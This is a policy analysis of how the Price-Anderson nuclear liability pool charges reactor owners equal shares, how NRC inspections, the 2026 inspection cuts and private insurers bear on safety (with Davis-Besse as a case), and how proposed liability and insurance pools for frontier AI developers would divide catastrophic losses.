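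The same formula would remove the jump in bills at 100 megawatts if small reactors joined the pool. Each 80-megawatt module would owe about $2 million, so splitting a plant into smaller units would no longer eliminate its bill. But basing shares on capacity would do almost nothing to improve safety, because an owner could not lower its bill by making repairs.

The published estimates differ by up to a factor of eleven, but any one of them could be wrong by a factor of ten, so exact risk ratings based on them would be hard to defend. Broad groups would be more reasonable, especially if they were based on power and nearby population, which outsiders can check. The NRC could later add accident probabilities from its own risk models of each plant, rather than from owners' assessments, which were made in different years and by different methods.

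Even then, the pool would have to keep the cost of rating reactors low. Based on the estimates for the worst accidents, a perfectly risk-rated share would cost Fermi 2's owner only about $57,000 a year more on average than an equal share. Legal fees from one serious dispute over the rating could exceed that.

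## Whether regulators and private insurers make up for the flat charge

Defenders of equal shares can rightly argue that, for most precautions, the retrospective premium doesn't need to reward safety, because the NRC enforces it and private insurers price it. The pressure from both far exceeds anything a risk-rated share of the pool would add. But insurers gain little when an owner reduces the size of a very large radiation release. That kind of safety depends mainly on the NRC, which voted in March 2026 to cut its routine inspections by more than a third.

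### How the NRC rates reactors

The NRC judges operating plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in April 2000 to replace a system that many people considered inconsistent and subjective. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes the process. Inspectors check seven areas at every plant. Three concern the reactor itself: preventing events that start accidents, keeping safety systems ready, and maintaining the barriers that hold radiation in. The other four are emergency preparedness, workers' exposure to radiation, the public's exposure, and security. The NRC stations at least two inspectors at each plant.

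Owners also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC gives each indicator and each inspection finding a color, from green (the least serious) through white and yellow to red. If a finding concerns a possible reactor accident, its color usually depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million is green, one in a million to one in 100,000 is white, one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red.

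The NRC uses the colors to place each plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix, and the column determines how the NRC responds. The simplified version below adds the plant's maximum retrospective premium.

| Column | What usually puts a plant there | What the NRC does | Maximum premium per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Routine inspection | $158 million |
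| 2 | One or two white results | Inspects the cause and the repair | $158 million |
| 3 | One yellow result, or several white ones in related areas | Also checks how far the problem extends | $158 million |
| 4 | A red result, several yellow ones, or long-lasting problems | Sends a large team to examine the whole plant, and may issue orders | $158 million |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does not allow the plant to operate | $158 million |

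Moving to a worse column costs the owner money. The NRC bills the plant for extra inspections, and the owner has to investigate the problem, fix it and convince the agency that it won't recur. A shutdown costs much more. At the 4 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $960,000 in sales each day it is closed. After 26 days, even if no reactor has had an accident, the owner has lost as much as the largest retrospective premium it could owe in a year for one accident.

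The ratings do not distinguish finely between plants, however. NRC inspectors documented 422 findings in 2019, and more than 99 percent were of very low significance, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Most plants are therefore in the first column most of the time, where an excellent plant gets the same treatment as an adequate one. INPO's five grades are meant to separate excellent plants from adequate ones, but INPO does not publish the grades.

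### If the premium followed the ratings

Suppose Congress made the owner of any reactor in column 3 or worse pay 20 percent more than the standard share. After an accident that exhausted the pool, the owner would owe an extra $31.6 million. But such accidents are so unlikely that the surcharge would average little per year. Under the worst-case estimates for eight reactors, the average cost to the pool is about $51,000 per reactor per year, so the surcharge would average about $10,000. Even if accidents were ten times as likely, it would average only about $100,000 a year, much less than the cost of closing the reactor for a day.

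A surcharge could still affect decisions in ways this average does not capture. Lenders might ask about it, and a company's directors might find a dollar figure easier to act on than a color rating.

Owners would also have a reason to fight the ratings, which inspectors have not always applied consistently. The number of green findings differed among the NRC's regional offices, most widely in 2013. Concerns about how inspectors decided whether a problem was more than minor came up repeatedly in surveys and reviews between 2015 and 2023. A company facing a surcharge could cite that history in court.

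The NRC also relies on plants' candor, as INPO's reviews do. Plants keep records of their own equipment failures and mistakes, which NRC inspectors read. Over ten years, the inspection procedure that covers these records produced 972 findings, more than any other procedure, according to the NRC staff. A surcharge might make employees more guarded in those records, and inspectors might hesitate to issue a finding that would add millions of dollars to a company's liabilities.

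This drawback is a reason to keep the NRC's ratings separate from the premium, especially since the expected gain from linking them is about $10,000 a year. It is a weaker reason to avoid using an insurer's rating, because private insurers already charge more for plants with poor regulatory records, and the NRC still gets the records it needs.

### The cuts to inspection

In 2024 Congress ordered the NRC to look for ways to improve its oversight, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactor owners. On July 1, 2025, the NRC began telling inspectors to make the minimum number of checks each procedure allows, instead of aiming for an average number. Its staff proposed much larger changes in February 2026, and the commissioners approved them on March 25 in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

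The table gives the staff's figures for a typical site. The older program was the one in force before July 2025.

| Area | Hours a year under the older program | Hours a year as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Finding and fixing problems, and following up events | 327 | 165 |
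| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

That is a cut of 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The commissioners also changed the staff's plan in two ways that affect the total. The staff had proposed a yearly engineering inspection of 175 hours, down from an average of 280, but the commissioners decided to hold it every three years, or about 58 hours a year. They also kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which the staff wanted to drop. It will take place every three years with two inspectors instead of four, and *Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, puts it at 35 hours a year.

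Together, these decisions appear to cut the total by about 80 more hours, to about 1,160. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), gives a slightly higher figure in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, which says inspectors will still spend more than 1,200 hours a year, and more if a plant's performance warrants it.

Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will also stop leading security drills, in which a mock attack force tests a plant's guards. Owners will then run the drills while the NRC observes.

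Another change will reduce the number of green findings in public inspection reports. Inspectors will document a green finding only if the problem had an actual impact, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not be relied on. If an error reduces a safety margin but the equipment can still do its job, they will treat it as minor, though the owner must still correct it. At least one staff member formally objected to the new threshold, and the NRC has not published the objection.

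#### Whether the record supports the cuts

The staff based its case on 25 years of improvement. The yearly number of "precursors" (events or equipment problems that made core damage more likely) fell by about 60 percent. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have averaged about half their rate in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Findings worse than green have been about 70 percent less common since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014, although part of that drop came from changes to the security thresholds.

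These figures are good evidence that American reactors run better than they did in 2000, but much weaker evidence that they will run as well with fewer inspections, because the NRC was inspecting each site for more than 2,000 hours a year while they improved. The staff acknowledged that it could not calculate from these trends how many inspection hours a plant needs. It also listed drawbacks of its plan, including that inspectors might miss hidden defects and be slower to notice early signs of decline.

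The NRC plans to review the results by December 2028, and the commissioners have said staff may restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Chairman Ho Nieh said in an NRC press release that the changes "right-size our oversight program". The agency has kept its resident inspectors, who can still notice problems day to day.

If inspections catch fewer problems, safety under the flat charge will depend more on owners' fear of losing their plants, INPO's reviews and insurers' prices. The new threshold for findings could also make those prices a less accurate reflection of risk, because the insurers who rate plants partly by their regulatory records will have fewer published findings to use.

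### What the liability insurers charge

ANI, which sells the primary policy, does charge according to risk. Arceneaux and colleagues write that it considers the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually affect the premium most. A second or third reactor at the same site gets a large discount because all the reactors there share one policy limit.

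The operating history is the part an owner can improve. ANI compares each reactor's radiation releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events with those of all the reactors it insures, then applies a credit or surcharge called the engineering rating factor. ANI also has engineers who examine plants, one of whom, Seth Breitmaier, was interviewed by the broker WTW (2026) about how insurers review nuclear projects.

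If the 1980s range of a 20 percent discount to a 30 percent surcharge still applies, the 2025 average premium of $1.1 million for a single-reactor site would become $880,000 for an excellent plant and $1.43 million for a poor one. That $550,000 annual difference exceeds the entire expected cost of the secondary layer to any of the eight reactors with published worst-case estimates, which was at most $108,000.

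#### Refunds after good years

ANI's premium is partly a deposit. The insurers put about 75 percent of it into a reserve for claims and keep the rest for expenses, taxes, commissions and profit. Ten years later, they return whatever part of the reserve the industry's claims record allows. They keep the investment income, which provides about half of what they earn from this insurance.

The table gives the premiums that the whole industry paid in selected years and the refunds that followed a decade later.

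| Year of premium | Premiums paid | Refunded ten years later | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $20.3 million | $9.1 million | 45% |
| 1989 | $71.1 million | $11.5 million | 16% |
| 1999 | $36.2 million | $22.0 million | 61% |
| 2008 | $76.0 million | $53.2 million | 70% |

The refund depends on claims across the industry, so a plant that never causes a claim can get a small refund because of losses elsewhere. An owner who prevents a claim shares the benefit with every other policyholder. Equal shares in the secondary layer have the same weakness.

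Refunds also reduce how much a good safety rating saves a plant's owner. If every owner gets 70 percent of its premium back after ten years, the $550,000 difference in premiums between an excellent plant and a poor one shrinks to $165,000. The poor plant's owner also goes without the other $385,000 for those ten years, so at 5 percent interest the difference in present value is about $314,000.

ANI does not apply its safety rating to the secondary layer. In 2019 it charged $30,000 per reactor, whatever the plant's record, to administer that policy and cover possible defaults, which raised about $3 million. In return, ANI promised to advance up to $30 million if owners failed to pay after one accident, or $60 million after more than one. The $30 million would cover just over one reactor's maximum annual payment.

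#### What premiums imply about accidents

Dubin and Rothwell inferred a 0.9 percent yearly chance of a serious accident from insurance prices by assuming that 40 percent of the premium covered expected claims. Refund records suggest the share was lower. Insurers later refunded about 47 percent of the premiums that the industry paid from 1985 to 1987, and after expenses, only about 28 percent was left for claims.

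Using 28 percent in the same calculation lowers the implied chance to about 0.6 percent, if Dubin and Rothwell used the premium before refunds. That is still about 20 times the NRC's estimate at the time. But insurers set those premiums before they knew how large the refunds would be, and the premiums also had to cover smaller claims. ANI told Arceneaux and colleagues that the industry has too few losses to set prices statistically and that underwriters rely mostly on judgment. Premiums can therefore show which plants ANI considers riskier, but they are poor evidence of how often it expects a disaster.

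### What the plant owners' mutual charges

NEIL, the reactor owners' mutual insurer, has more at stake in preventing reactor damage because it covers damage to the plants and lost output. It is now the only company selling the property insurance the NRC requires for stabilizing and cleaning up a site after an accident.

NEIL belongs to the companies it insures, and it charges lower premiums for plants with better INPO grades. The owners have in effect agreed to let a confidential review by their peers influence what each of them pays. INPO's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to work out how much a grade changes a plant's premium.

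After heavy losses, NEIL can also charge each member up to ten times its annual premium. If a better INPO grade lowers the annual premium, it also lowers this limit. The companies that owe equal shares under Price-Anderson already belong to another pool in which safer plants have less to pay after someone else's accident. This weakens the claim that tying retrospective premiums to safety ratings would destroy cooperation among owners, though NEIL's members chose these terms rather than having Congress impose them.

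NEIL also covers part of the liability for harm to the public. In 2019 ANI's member companies kept 66 percent of the risk on each primary policy and passed 27.1 percent to NEIL and the rest to insurers abroad. NEIL's share of the $450 million policy then in force was about $122 million. The law treats that policy as private insurance, but because NEIL is the owners' mutual, an accident that harmed the public near one plant would have cost the other owners money before the secondary layer paid anything.

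#### The damage that insurers do not price

An insurer's interest in preventing damage ends at the limit of its policy. If an accident causes $10 billion in public claims, ANI and its reinsurers lose $500 million. They would lose the same amount if better evacuation plans or a stronger containment building reduced those claims to $5 billion. NEIL would save little, because the reactor would be wrecked either way.

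The $5 billion saving would go to the secondary layer, and because reactors share that layer equally, the owner of a single reactor would get only about 1 percent of it. Private premiums are unlikely to make up the difference. ANI charges more for plants in populated areas, but an owner can't move an existing reactor.

The NRC does require these precautions, and its emergency-preparedness inspections test whether owners maintain them. The staff's plan cut those inspections from 144 hours a year to 63, the largest proportional cut in the plan. The staff explained that inspectors had not found significant problems in the areas they would now visit every two years instead of every year. That may be a sound use of inspectors' time, but this is the kind of safety that owners have the least financial reason to maintain without inspections.

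### Davis-Besse

Corrosion at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant owned by FirstEnergy, tested the NRC, INPO and the insurers at once. The water in the plant's reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. In the 1990s, a tube that passes through the lid of the reactor vessel cracked and began to leak. When workers came to repair it in March 2002, they found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water at that spot.

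NRC inspectors knew of several signs of trouble at Davis-Besse but did not recognize what they meant. Rust-colored deposits covered parts of the reactor lid during a shutdown in 2000, and rust and boric acid had been clogging filters inside the containment building. The NRC's new oversight process rated the plant a good performer that needed only routine inspection.

In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up in similar tubes at another plant, the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refueling shutdown, planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant sooner, but the agency accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced that decision.

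INPO had also been reviewing the plant, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its reviewers missed the corrosion or gave warnings that the company didn't act on. After the discovery, INPO sent its members a formal account of the failure and asked them to examine their own commitment to safety. Neither ANI nor NEIL is known to have detected the corrosion, although both had a financial reason to look for it.

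#### What it cost the owner

The plant stayed closed for two years, and FirstEnergy spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement power. The NRC gave the plant a red finding and fined the company $5.45 million. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the agency about the condition of the lid.

FirstEnergy could be charged the same maximum for Davis-Besse as other owners for each of their reactors before the discovery, during the shutdown and after the restart. No owner had to pay a retrospective premium, because the lining held and the public suffered no damage.

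FirstEnergy also sought money from NEIL. To support the insurance claim, its experts argued that the worst corrosion had developed quickly, shortly before the shutdown, which would have made it harder to notice. The company had earlier told the NRC that the corrosion had gone on for years. The NRC demanded an explanation in May 2007, and FirstEnergy withdrew the claim that December. If NRC findings determined a company's share of the pool, the company would have a similar financial reason to revise its account of what went wrong.

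#### Whether a risk-rated share would have helped

The NRC later estimated that the damaged lid and related defects had created about a 0.6 percent chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown, more than 100 times the recent average for an American reactor. If 19 percent of such meltdowns became major accidents, as in the French estimates, and each exhausted today's pool, the defects would have added about $17 million to the pool's expected losses for that year. With four reactors, FirstEnergy would have borne about $720,000 of that through equal shares, and the other owners the rest.

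A risk-rated share would have made FirstEnergy responsible for nearly all of the $17 million, but only if someone had known about the corrosion. The NRC considered the plant a good performer in 2001, so a premium based on NRC ratings would have been normal or even discounted. A rule that made the responsible company pay more after an accident, as Germany's did, would not have depended on finding the defect in advance.

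Even that rule might not have changed much, because FirstEnergy's managers already had a strong financial reason to clean and inspect the lid and still put it off. The company stood to lose the reactor in an accident, and the corrosion eventually cost it $600 million without one. The managers seem to have misjudged the danger or given more weight to keeping the plant running, and a larger bill for a disaster they did not expect would probably have had little effect.

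### How much safety the flat charge costs

Where the NRC inspects thoroughly, the flat charge probably reduces safety very little. Owners who neglect their plants risk shutdowns that cost nearly $1 million a day, and they pay more for private insurance. Based on published estimates of worst-case accidents, perfect risk-rating would change the typical owner's expected payment by tens of thousands of dollars a year. That is too little to justify most repairs at a nuclear plant, and far too little to substitute for inspections.

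The amounts in that comparison are fairly well supported. The NRC publishes its inspection hours and its responses to poor performance, insurers have reported their average premiums and refunds, and a long shutdown is expensive at any reasonable electricity price. The accident estimates are less well supported. If they are too low by a factor of ten, risk-rating would be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to some owners, about as much as ANI's safety adjustment.

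Whether these pressures prevent accidents is more a matter of judgment, because nobody appears to have measured how much ANI's surcharges or NEIL's use of INPO grades improves safety. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages, and that some have failed to do so because they underpriced risk to win customers. ANI has no rival for its customers, so it can be strict without losing them, but that doesn't show that its inspections work. The fall in precursor events since 2000 is consistent with good work by the NRC, INPO, the insurers and the owners, but the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

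The flat charge is most likely to reduce safety in emergency planning and other measures that limit harm outside the plant, because owners and insurers both keep so little of the money these measures save. It also offers no protection when the NRC misses a defect, but neither would a premium based on the NRC's ratings.

The 2026 cuts make both problems more important. As one of the smaller changes, the NRC's staff recommended spending fewer hours checking for boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse. The staff based this on inspectors' survey responses and the industry's good performance. The agency's review in December 2028 may be too early to judge the change, because the leak at Davis-Besse went on for years before anyone found the hole.

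## Proposals for a shared pool among frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that these companies insure one another or pay for one another's disasters, and several cite Price-Anderson as a precedent. As proposed, none of the plans described here would charge every developer the same amount. Some would set contributions by size or risk, while others focus on who must carry insurance and don't specify each member's share.

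### Losses too large for one company

Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses these figures to show what a developer might owe if someone used its AI to disable infrastructure or design a worse virus. If a company could pay only $50 billion after a disaster on Katrina's scale, victims would bear the other $75 billion, and the company would have little financial reason to prevent that part of the loss.

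Ordinary insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) reports that the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy and that AIG and Great American soon followed. Insurers have long used nine criteria to judge whether they can cover a new risk. Generative AI fails three and strains five more, according to a Geneva Association analysis cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

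Trout asked insurers what they might offer for AI catastrophes. He expects a few would sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. The average nuclear site pays about 0.3 percent of its $500 million limit, so an AI developer's rate would be at least 20 times as high.

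In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about the insurance industry's total capacity. They think private markets could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but not most losses above about $50 billion. Both estimates could be right, because insurers with enough capital may still refuse to cover a risk they can't price. Three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one defect could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

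### Compulsory insurance for a few developers

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed adapting nuclear liability law to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove the developer was at fault. The developer alone would be liable, up to a legal cap, and would have to carry insurance. Price-Anderson has a similar effect for victims of reactor accidents.

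Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own resources, so that the cap would barely reduce what the company stood to lose. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. His companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), considers the government as insurer of last resort for losses that private insurers cannot cover.

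Lawmakers would first have to decide which events the pool would cover. Trout suggests defining them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or what was harmed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which "AI incidents" would qualify. A reactor accident happens at a known site with a licensed operator, while harm from an AI model might involve the developer, another company that built a product on the model, and a criminal who misused it.

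Trout also thinks compulsory insurance would correct a bias in who leads the industry. The developers that most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, because they move fastest. An annual premium would give them a definite cost to plan for, even if they thought a disaster was unlikely.

#### The 2025 version

In December 2025 Trout proposed a more specific mandate, under which a handful of developers would each need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Their policies could not exclude chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, attacks on critical infrastructure, or failures caused by the widespread use of AI agents (systems that take actions with little human supervision). The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating.

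Developers also could not use a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. If this were allowed, a large developer could meet the requirement by moving money within its own business, without an outsider judging its safety. Smaller developers would then have to buy cover in a market that their largest competitors had left.

Trout would encourage the developers to form an industry mutual like NEIL. It could return any surplus to its members and, as INPO does, borrow their engineers. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make commercial insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects that to cost more and do less to prevent accidents than a mutual, so the threat of it would give developers a reason to cooperate.

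Trout does not specify the members' shares. Each developer would need a large policy, but their premiums could differ even if their cover were equal. He suggests in a footnote that if the mandate included smaller developers, the required cover could grow with their activity.

Suppose five developers formed a mutual and each paid $150 million a year for $2 billion of cover, a rate within the 6 to 10 percent range. The mutual would collect $750 million a year, so even without claims or expenses it would need more than two and a half years to save enough for one full payout. Until then it would need reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy) or the right to demand more from its members after a loss.

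If the AI mutual could charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, as NEIL can, it could raise another $7.5 billion, or $1.5 billion from each developer. The premium formula would therefore determine the most each member could owe after a disaster. If the founders chose equal premiums, these obligations would be close to Price-Anderson's equal shares.

Risk-rated premiums would be hard to set. Trout cites the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to judge how much riskier one AI company is than another. He replies that insurers can require safety practices as a condition of cover and charge by rough measures such as the size of a company's operations. He accepts that pricing by such measures may not reward care, but thinks it could still discourage developers from releasing products too quickly or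 too widely.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which could benefit from wider demand for AI insurance. AIUC did not fund the 2025 paper, and he had already recommended compulsory insurance in 2024, when he described himself as an independent researcher. The idea therefore doesn't seem to have come from his job, but his job is still relevant to judging his optimism about insurers.

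### Making rivals pay the remainder

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student and former fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes what he calls shared residual liability. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, which require insurers to help pay the claims of a member that has become insolvent. Under his main version, a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until it could pay no more. The other frontier developers would then cover the rest in proportion to how risky each of them was:

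**a rival's payment = unpaid damages × the rival's risk score ÷ the total risk scores of all rivals**

If a developer caused $100 billion in damage and could pay $30 billion, its rivals would owe the other $70 billion. A rival with 20 percent of the rivals' combined risk score would owe $14 billion. Price-Anderson's pool, by contrast, starts paying once a site's insurance runs out, even if the owner could afford to pay more.

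Friedman expects this debt to make rivals cooperate on safety. A tool that keeps AI systems under their developers' control may be hard to sell profitably because other companies can copy it. If a developer were liable for its rivals' disasters, it would gain by giving them the tool. Developers might also agree on outside audits or create mutual insurers to cover their new liabilities, as many large American law firms have done for malpractice claims. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove legal doubt about such cooperation.

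Friedman's plan works only if courts find the first developer liable, since otherwise there is no unpaid judgment to divide. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill that would hold frontier developers strictly liable. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the company holds the evidence about a model's design and training. Such a law would make Friedman's pool more likely to pay, but legislators would still need a rule for dividing the cost.

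Friedman's two articles on the plan set no limit on what rivals could owe. A loss as large as the pandemic's could make the rivals insolvent too, and victims would still go unpaid.

#### What the suggested formula rewards

Friedman suggests estimating a developer's riskiness from its compute (the computing power it uses), the number of parameters in its models (the numerical values they learn during training) and its revenue from AI. Friedman's shorter article, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, lists only compute and revenue.

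All three inputs measure size. Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute and must split a $10 billion bill left by a third company. If compute alone determined their shares, each would owe $5 billion. The table shows what would happen if the first developer changed its behavior and the second did not.

| Change by the first developer | Its payment | The second developer's payment |
|---|---|---|
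| None | $5.00 billion | $5.00 billion |
| Halves its own chance of causing a disaster, with the same compute | $5.00 billion | $5.00 billion |
| Uses 10 percent more compute to test for dangers | $5.24 billion | $4.76 billion |
| Halves its compute | $3.33 billion | $6.67 billion |

A developer that becomes safer without changing size saves nothing, and extra safety testing raises its bill because the testing adds to its compute total. Lawmakers could exclude safety work from that total, but developers would then have a reason to label other work as safety research.

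The other inputs have similar problems. Friedman himself warns that a regulation based on a fixed number of parameters could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs can do more with fewer parameters. A liability formula that counted parameters would have the same weakness. Revenue gives some idea of how many customers use a company's models and how much the company can pay, but a developer that gave away a dangerous model might have little revenue.

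Size is still somewhat related to risk, since wider use gives a model more chances to cause harm. But Trout criticizes compensation funds that raise money through fixed charges on activity, such as the American oil spill fund's tax on each barrel. He says they leave moral hazard unchecked and make sense only alongside strict regulation. A charge on each unit of compute would resemble the oil tax, although Friedman's plan would have the responsible company pay first.

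Friedman compares his formula to the one the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses to charge banks for deposit insurance, which combines financial and risk measures. His examples include no direct measure of care, but they are only examples, so lawmakers could add audit results or tests of a developer's safeguards. The plan would then give companies a reason to be safer as well as smaller, if the tests were reliable.

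#### Friedman's answer on moral hazard

A developer might take less care if it expected its rivals to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main safeguard is an "exhaustion threshold", under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible company can pay no more. In the $100 billion example, that company would lose $30 billion with or without the pool.

This largely answers the objection, but it doesn't give the responsible company a new reason to limit very large losses. If a precaution had reduced the damage from $100 billion to $60 billion, the company would still have been ruined, and its rivals would have saved the $40 billion difference. Most of the new pressure for such precautions would therefore have to come from the rivals.

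Friedman is unsure that the pool should always wait to pay until a developer has exhausted its own money. Bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety research or let a less careful company buy the developer's technology and hire its staff. He considers having the pool start paying at a fixed dollar amount, at a percentage of what the developer can pay, or when a public authority decides that it should.

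If the threshold were $10 billion, the company in the example would keep $20 billion that it could have paid, and its rivals would owe $90 billion. To limit the moral hazard this creates, Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the company must repay. The company could also lose access to government grants and regulatory safe harbors. Repayment could restore much of the lost incentive, but only if the company survived and earned enough to repay the loans.

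He also relies on risk-based shares to encourage care when the threshold is lower. Those shares determine what a company pays for its rivals' disasters, so they do not directly make it pay more for its own. The shares would not reward extra care if they were based only on compute, parameters and revenue. A lower threshold would therefore need either enforceable repayment or a much better measure of safety.

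Friedman argues that any remaining moral hazard could be useful, because companies that expected their rivals to be reckless would watch them more closely. At present, the public bears any costs of a developer's recklessness that the developer cannot pay. His argument is plausible if rivals can inspect one another's work and demand changes. INPO gave reactor owners a way to do this, but AI developers doing the same would have to reveal valuable secrets to direct competitors.

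### Pools for more ordinary losses

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to carry private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federally backed reinsurance would cover extreme events. Stetler draws on insurance for nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods, and medical malpractice.

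Stetler's tiers resemble Price-Anderson's, but his industry pool would cover losses that happen often enough to leave a claims record, rather than the rare disasters whose cost reactor owners share. The pool could use that record to charge members with more claims a higher price. For catastrophes, what developers paid the government for reinsurance would matter more than the pool's prices. Stetler's outline of the plan gives no formula for either charge.

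Afroze is much more specific about contributions, though her pools are for companies that sell or use AI in finance, health care and hiring. For example, a company that used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year might have to join. Contributions would rise with the number of people a member's systems affected and fall if the member carried out regular bias audits, kept humans involved in decisions and prepared for incidents. The formula would be public, so members could see how much each improvement would save them.

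After paying victims, a pool would try to recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking caused the harm. A careless company could therefore pay more both before and after an accident.

Afroze bases the idea on the mutual clubs that shipowners began forming in 1855. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's oceangoing tonnage. They share individual claims above $10 million and can call on a total of about $9 billion for the largest ones. The clubs are good evidence that competitors can insure one another against serious losses. But they cover many ships and can inspect them against established standards, while a frontier developers' pool would have few members and little experience of the disasters it covered.

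Her suggested AI pools would also be much smaller. Each sector would pay for claims up to $50 million, all the sectors would share losses between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Her list of safety practices suits hiring or lending decisions better than frontier catastrophes, since a bias audit would provide little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

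### A mutual backed by investors and the government

Trout and colleagues propose addressing catastrophes caused by frontier models with a combination of a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, changes to liability law and government support. One reason they give for a mutual is that it could fund safety research that individual companies may neglect because their rivals would benefit too.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors deposit the full amount in advance and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes AI catastrophe bonds with terms that encourage higher safety standards. Trout and colleagues see a smaller role for these bonds because they are an expensive form of cover. In cyber insurance, they supply only about 0.5 percent of the total. Investors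 also know far less than developers about the risk, so they would need costly expert assessments to price it.

The liability changes could include strict liability and Friedman's plan for charging rivals. If there were both a mutual insurer and residual liability, a developer might help pay an ordinary claim through its premium and a larger one through a special charge. Lawmakers could use different formulas for the two payments.

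The government would cover losses beyond the private layers. In return, it could require developers to improve security, be more transparent and pay premiums. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which private evaluators could not produce.

Trout and colleagues overstate what Price-Anderson provides for large reactors when they present it as a three-layer precedent in which the government pays for the third layer. Congress has promised only to consider further relief, so a guaranteed federal payment for AI disasters would go beyond the act.

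They do not give a rule for dividing the mutual's costs. But for policies covering businesses that use AI agents, they recommend prices that reflect test results, safeguards and how the business uses the system. They expect insurance for frontier developers to use many of the same audits and tests. This suggests that they prefer risk-rated premiums, but they do not say how much a safer developer would save.

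The report's 37 authors include four from AIUC, several from insurers and brokers, and one each from the frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The insurance companies could gain business if developers and their customers bought more cover. The report states that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer, so the Anthropic and OpenAI employees have not committed their companies to joining or paying for a pool.

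### Where equal shares might still appear

The table compares the plans by how members would divide a loss and whether a more careful member would pay less.

| Plan | How members would divide losses | Would a more careful member pay less? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance, preferably through a mutual | Members' shares left open | Only if the insurer could assess its safety |
| Shared residual liability | By estimated riskiness | Not if size were the only measure |
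| Three tiers of insurance | No formula in the outline | Depends on the pool's rules |
| Pools by business sector | By scale of use and safety practices | Yes |
| Mutual, bonds, liability changes and government support | Members' shares left open | Probably, if audits and tests affected premiums |

The plans that cite nuclear power as a success adopt its compulsory insurance and layers of cover, but they do not recommend its flat charge. Trout and colleagues say that the nuclear industry pays for the second layer "collectively", but do not discuss how the reactor owners divide the bill.

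Members of a mutual could still pay equal shares if they could not agree on how to rate one another's risk. The long delay over a risk-based formula for nuclear suppliers suggests that agreement could take years. AI developers under pressure to start a pool quickly might settle for equal premiums, at least at first.

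## Whether equal shares would suit a few unequal AI developers

Equal shares would suit AI developers less well than they suit reactor owners, mainly because AI developers differ widely in what they can pay. An equal share of a $10 billion loss could cost a small developer twice its yearly revenue and a large one about 3 percent of its yearly revenue. Each member of a five-company pool would have more reason to prevent accidents than the owner of one reactor has in a pool of 95. However, one member's failure to pay would also do far more harm in the smaller pool.

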